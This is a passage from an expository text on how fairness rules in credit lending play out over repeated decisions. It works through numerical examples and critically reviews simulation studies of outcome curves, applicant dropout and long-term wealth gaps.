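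A broader measure of well-being can replace the score only if someone can estimate how a loan changes that measure. Chen and colleagues tried to do this with phone data, such as mobile-money balances and the number of cities a person visited. A lender could collect such data cheaply for everyone who installs its app, but the data can be hard to interpret, since a trip to another city may mean that the person has a new job or is looking for one.

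## What changes when decisions are repeated

An outcome curve covers one round of decisions. Liu and colleagues modeled a single round because the designer of a selection system usually knows how long it will run before someone evaluates it and perhaps redesigns it, and one round can represent that period. They added that the model can mathematically be applied repeatedly, but that over longer periods changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effects of selection.

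The point about the economy is a good reason to distrust forecasts many rounds ahead. The point about redesign is weaker, because a bank that redesigns its policy has to start from the scores the old policy produced.

### A second round in the running example

Suppose each of the five bands covers 75 credit-score points, so a repayment moves a borrower up one band and a default moves them down two. To keep Δ(x) unchanged, assume that scores can rise above band 5, where the chance of repayment stays at 96 per cent, and fall below band 1, where it stays at 40 per cent. The table shows group A before any lending and after one round under each rule.

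| Score | Before | Maximum utility | Outcome-maximising | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.100 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.004 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.088 |
| 1 or less | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.464 |
| **Selection rate at the new peak** | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.268 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
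| **Δμ at the new peak** | 14.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

The new curves differ from the old one only in the lengths of their segments. Under equal opportunity, the bank lent to everyone with score 2, and 60 per cent of them repaid and moved up to score 3, where another loan would help them on average. The segment with a slope of +21 is therefore longer, and the peak is higher and further to the right. Another 14.4 per cent of the group fell into the lowest band after defaulting. Under maximum utility, the people the bank refused kept their scores, so the peak hardly moved.

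Group B's scores change too, so the bank has to solve its problem again with two new distributions.

| Rule | Rate in A, round 1 | Δμ, round 1 | Rate in A, round 2 | Δμ, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum utility | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.188 | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| Outcome-maximising | 0.3 | 14.4 | 0.268 | 16.8 | 31.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.456 | 20.5 | 30.4 |
| Demographic parity | 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.752 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

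Equal opportunity was behind maximum utility after one round but is ahead after two. Demographic parity is still last, although its second round raises the group's average.

The number of rounds also changes which loans are worth making. A loan to someone with score 2 costs that person 15 points on average. If the bank keeps lending to those who repay, then over three rounds the expected change is

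−15 + 0.60 × (21 + 0.76 × 57) = +23.6 points

Over two rounds it is still negative, at −2.4. A bank that wanted the best outcome for group A would therefore start by lending to 30 per cent of the group if it looked one or two rounds ahead, but to 60 per cent if it looked three ahead.

All of this assumes that people become more likely to repay when their scores rise. The one-round model does not need that assumption, because it stops once the scores have changed. Suppose instead that each person's chance of repaying is fixed, and that band 2 consists of equal numbers of people with chances of 80 and 40 per cent. Those who repay once and reach score 3 will repay again about 67 per cent of the time rather than 76, so a second loan gains them nothing on average. If the bank kept relying on the scores, the two-round total under equal opportunity would fall from 30.4 to 26.6 points, only just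 above the total under maximum utility.

### Early studies of repeated decisions

D'Amour, Srinivasan and other Google researchers ran simulations that extended the lending model to many rounds (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). A lender that equalised true positive rates at every step did not equalise them over the whole simulation. Suppose the true positive rate is 50 per cent in both groups in one year and 80 per cent in both the next. If group B each year has 100 applicants who would repay, its overall rate is 65 per cent. If group A has 100 in the first year but only 50 in the second, its overall rate is 60 per cent, and a regulator who checked each year separately would miss the gap.

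Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, let people's ability to repay change, rather than only their scores. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, the share in the next round is

m(1 − q) + kq

where m is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and k is the chance that a qualified person stays so. Both depend on how many people the bank accepts. In the long run, q settles at m/(1 − k + m) if m and k stay fixed.

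Acceptance can raise people's later qualifications by giving them resources (a "leg-up" effect) or lower them by reducing the incentive to make an effort (a "lack of motivation" effect). Suppose a bank accepts 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people. After a loan, 90 per cent of the qualified stay qualified and 30 per cent of the unqualified become qualified. After a refusal, the figures are 70 and 10 per cent. In the long run, half the group is qualified. If a fairness criterion raises the two acceptance rates to 90 and 40 per cent, the qualified share rises to 60 per cent. But if the figures for loans and refusals are swapped, the same criterion lowers the share from 50 to 44 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that one criterion can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people respond to decisions.

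Creager and colleagues tested what happens over many rounds when the model is slightly wrong. They simulated a lender under equal opportunity and replaced each group's repayment function with a single pooled one, first only in the lender's calculations and then in the borrowers' actual behaviour. The lender's profit changed little in either case, but the groups' average scores changed more, especially in the second. A bank could therefore forecast its profits well for years while its forecasts for borrowers were badly wrong.

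### Separating the effects of a policy over time

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure fairness by each group's expected total gain in qualifications over many rounds. They split this gain into three parts by comparing the lender's policy with two hypothetical ones. In the first, the lender refuses everyone. In the second, people's scores evolve as they do under the real policy, but each round's gain is calculated as if the lender had refused everyone in that round.

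- The **direct** part is the difference between the real policy and the mixed one.
- The **delayed** part is the difference between the mixed policy and refusing everybody.
- The **spurious** part is what people would gain if the lender refused everybody.

The direct part is the outcome curve's Δμ summed over all the rounds, with each loan's effect measured against a refusal, so an effect can be direct without being immediate. In the running example, where a refusal changes nothing, the delayed and spurious parts are zero. All 30.4 points under equal opportunity count as direct, although two-thirds of them come in the second round and depend on what happened in the first.

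Lear and Zhang connect the direct part to "benefit fairness", which requires that people in different groups who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Benefit fairness need not give the groups equal gains. In the running example, the maximum-utility rule satisfies it because people with the same score have the same Δ(x) and get the same treatment. Yet group B's average rises by 49.2 points and group A's by 12.3, because more of group B's members have high scores.

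Their experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its decisions to increase a long-run reward. They estimated repayment chances from a home-credit data set and records of Lending Club, an online lender, and let scores drift up or down independently of any loan. Their two methods penalise unequal total gains, and one also penalises departures from benefit fairness. They compared these methods with a lender that pursued only profit, one also penalised for unequal opportunity, and one penalised for differences between the groups' score distributions.

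Both new methods left a smaller gap in total gains than the other three. The simpler one earned roughly as much as those three, while adding benefit fairness usually reduced profit. Training changed the direct part of the gap more than the delayed part. The paper presents these results mainly as graphs, averaged over several runs because single runs varied widely. The results suggest that, over many rounds, a lender can narrow a gap in outcomes more effectively by targeting outcomes than by equalising approvals.

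### Lending as an investment

In one round, a loan to someone with score 3 costs the bank 0.2 units. But 76 per cent of these borrowers repay and move up to score 4, where the next loan earns the bank 0.6. Over two rounds, the expected profit is

−0.2 + 0.76 × 0.6 = +0.256 units

A bank that looks two rounds ahead would therefore lend to people with score 3 even if no fairness criterion applied, and group A would reach the peak of its first-round outcome curve.

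Jabbari and Wang tested this idea on a million simulated people over 100 rounds. They compared four policies:

- A short-sighted policy maximises profit in the current round.
- An investment policy maximises the expected growth in scores.
- A relaxed-gap policy maximises profit but allows only a small expected difference between the groups' average scores.
- A zero-gap policy forces that expected difference to zero in every round.

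The investment policy reduced the gap between the groups and earned more than the other three policies. Jabbari and Wang conclude that the high cost of fairness they found for a single round comes largely from the short horizon, provided the lender can bear the early losses.

The mechanism depends on scores having a maximum. People whose expected change is positive tend to rise until they reach it, so those in both groups who can benefit from loans end up with similar scores. The bank then earns the highest possible profit on them.

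Their theorems need strong conditions to make this drift reliable. In one version, the people who receive loans must almost never default, and each success must cut a person's chance of failure to a third or less. The running example does not meet the first condition, because people with score 3 default 24 per cent of the time. The simulation did not meet the second condition either, and the policy still worked, so that condition may be stricter than necessary. In another version, the lender makes many loans to each person before updating their score. With a gain of one point, a penalty of two and 100 rounds, the theorem requires roughly 70 loans per person in every round.

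A more serious limit is that the investment policy never lends to people whom a loan would harm on average. In the running example, this excludes 70 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. If everyone else rose to the maximum score of 5, group A's average would rise from 2.2 to 2.5 bands and group B's from 4.05 to 4.65, so the gap would widen from 1.85 to 2.15 bands. Jabbari and Wang assume that the summed scores of people who can benefit, divided by the size of the whole group, are higher in the advantaged group. The example meets this condition, so the condition alone does not ensure that the gap narrows. The two groups also need similar shares of people who can benefit.

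### When people stop applying

So far everyone has applied in every round. If half of group A stops applying, regardless of score, and the bank still approves the top 30 per cent of applicants, it lends to only 15 per cent of the group. The group's average then rises by 7.2 points instead of 14.4.

In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. When the lender had no fairness constraint, measured fairness seemed to improve because disadvantaged applicants were leaving.

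*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds a lending simulator around this response. The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from a standard data set on American incomes. The average loan is about $30,000. A borrower who repays gains 17 per cent of the loan, and the lender earns 18 per cent interest. After a default, the lender loses the whole loan and the borrower's wealth stays the same. Each person has a fixed chance of default between 5 and 25 per cent, and within each group that chance is higher for poorer people.

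In lending simulations by Palit and colleagues, richer groups apply more often, and each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group. Men start out wealthier, so they apply more, receive more loans and get further ahead. Even when the lender approved everyone, men's wealth ended up growing ten times as fast as women's. Palit and colleagues chose the strength of these responses, so we can't tell from the simulations how fast such a gap would grow among real borrowers.

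Lenders with different objectives trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran for 3,000 more, with 200 decisions per episode. The table shows results for lenders that account for how their decisions change who applies.

| Lender's objective | Profit, as share of maximum | Final wealth gap | Men's growth relative to women's | Men and women who never got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | $1.18 million | 4.7 | not reported |
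| Profit and equal opportunity | 99% | $1.09 million | 4.0 | 24% and 21% |
| Profit and equal wealth, adjustable weight | 17% | $72,000 | 1.06 | none |
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weight | 65% | $47,000 | 1.05 | 1% and 1% |

Under equal opportunity, which does not constrain who applies, men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans. Across three versions of the objective, 15 to 26 per cent of each group never received a loan.

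The criterion itself may not have caused this. The lender met the required equality early on, and within 40 episodes the weight on fairness fell almost to zero. After that, the lender behaved much like the one that pursued only profit.

The equal-wealth lender kept two-thirds of the maximum profit only when Palit and colleagues fixed the weight on fairness in advance. When the weight adjusted itself, as it did for the equal-opportunity lender, profit fell to 17 per cent of the maximum. The gap between men's and women's wealth also widened rather than closed, from about $13,000 to $47,000. But the average person gained around $750,000 over the same period, so men's and women's wealth grew at almost the same rate.

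The averages in the table are also signed, so runs in which men finished ahead offset runs in which women did. The average size of the gap, regardless of who was ahead, was $252,000 under the adjustable weight, compared with $72,000 in the table. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, the average size rose to about $1.2 million, with wide variation between runs.

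They conclude that long-term equity requires a lender that anticipates changes in who applies, but their own results cast doubt on this. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning method that ignores such changes, earned 70 per cent of the maximum profit under the equal-wealth objective and ended with a gap of only $8,000. They set this method aside because it settled on nearly the same cut-off under most objectives. That makes it a poor tool for comparing objectives, but it does not invalidate the result.

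### Does Eutopia refute the 2018 result?

Defaults cost borrowers nothing in Eutopia, so Δ(x) is positive for everyone. On a $30,000 loan, it ranges from about $3,800 for the riskiest people to $4,800 for the safest. The outcome curve therefore rises all the way to a selection rate of one and has no harm threshold. The harm that Liu and colleagues found came from lending too much, which cannot hurt anyone in Eutopia, so this setting doesn't support Palit and colleagues' claim that the equal-wealth objective "finally refutes the delayed impact of fairness".

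The simulator therefore cannot test the 2018 finding. It reproduces a different problem, in which a lender satisfies a fairness criterion while the gap between the groups grows. The success of an outcome-based objective does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who also proposed one.

Some of Eutopia's conclusions would change if defaults hurt borrowers. A small penalty would make little difference, because even the riskiest people repay 75 per cent of the time. Loans would harm these people on average only if a default cost them more than 51 per cent of the loan. If a default cost the full amount of the loan, people with a default chance above 14.5 per cent, who make up 52 per cent of each group, would lose on average. Lending to everybody would then lower average wealth by about $165 per loan.

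With that penalty for default, the people who never got a loan under equal opportunity might be better off without one. They were mostly riskier than average, since 11 per cent of that lender's loans defaulted, against 15 per cent in the whole population. The equal-wealth lender with the adjustable weight served everyone, but 14.5 per cent of its loans defaulted, so its borrowers would gain almost nothing on average. Palit and colleagues' praise for inclusive lending depends on the assumption that defaulting doesn't harm borrowers.

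The finding about applications depends much less on them. If men with a 5 per cent chance of default apply four times as often as equally safe women, men as a group will still gain more from borrowing, even if each default costs the full value of the loan. Approving both groups at the same rate will not correct this.
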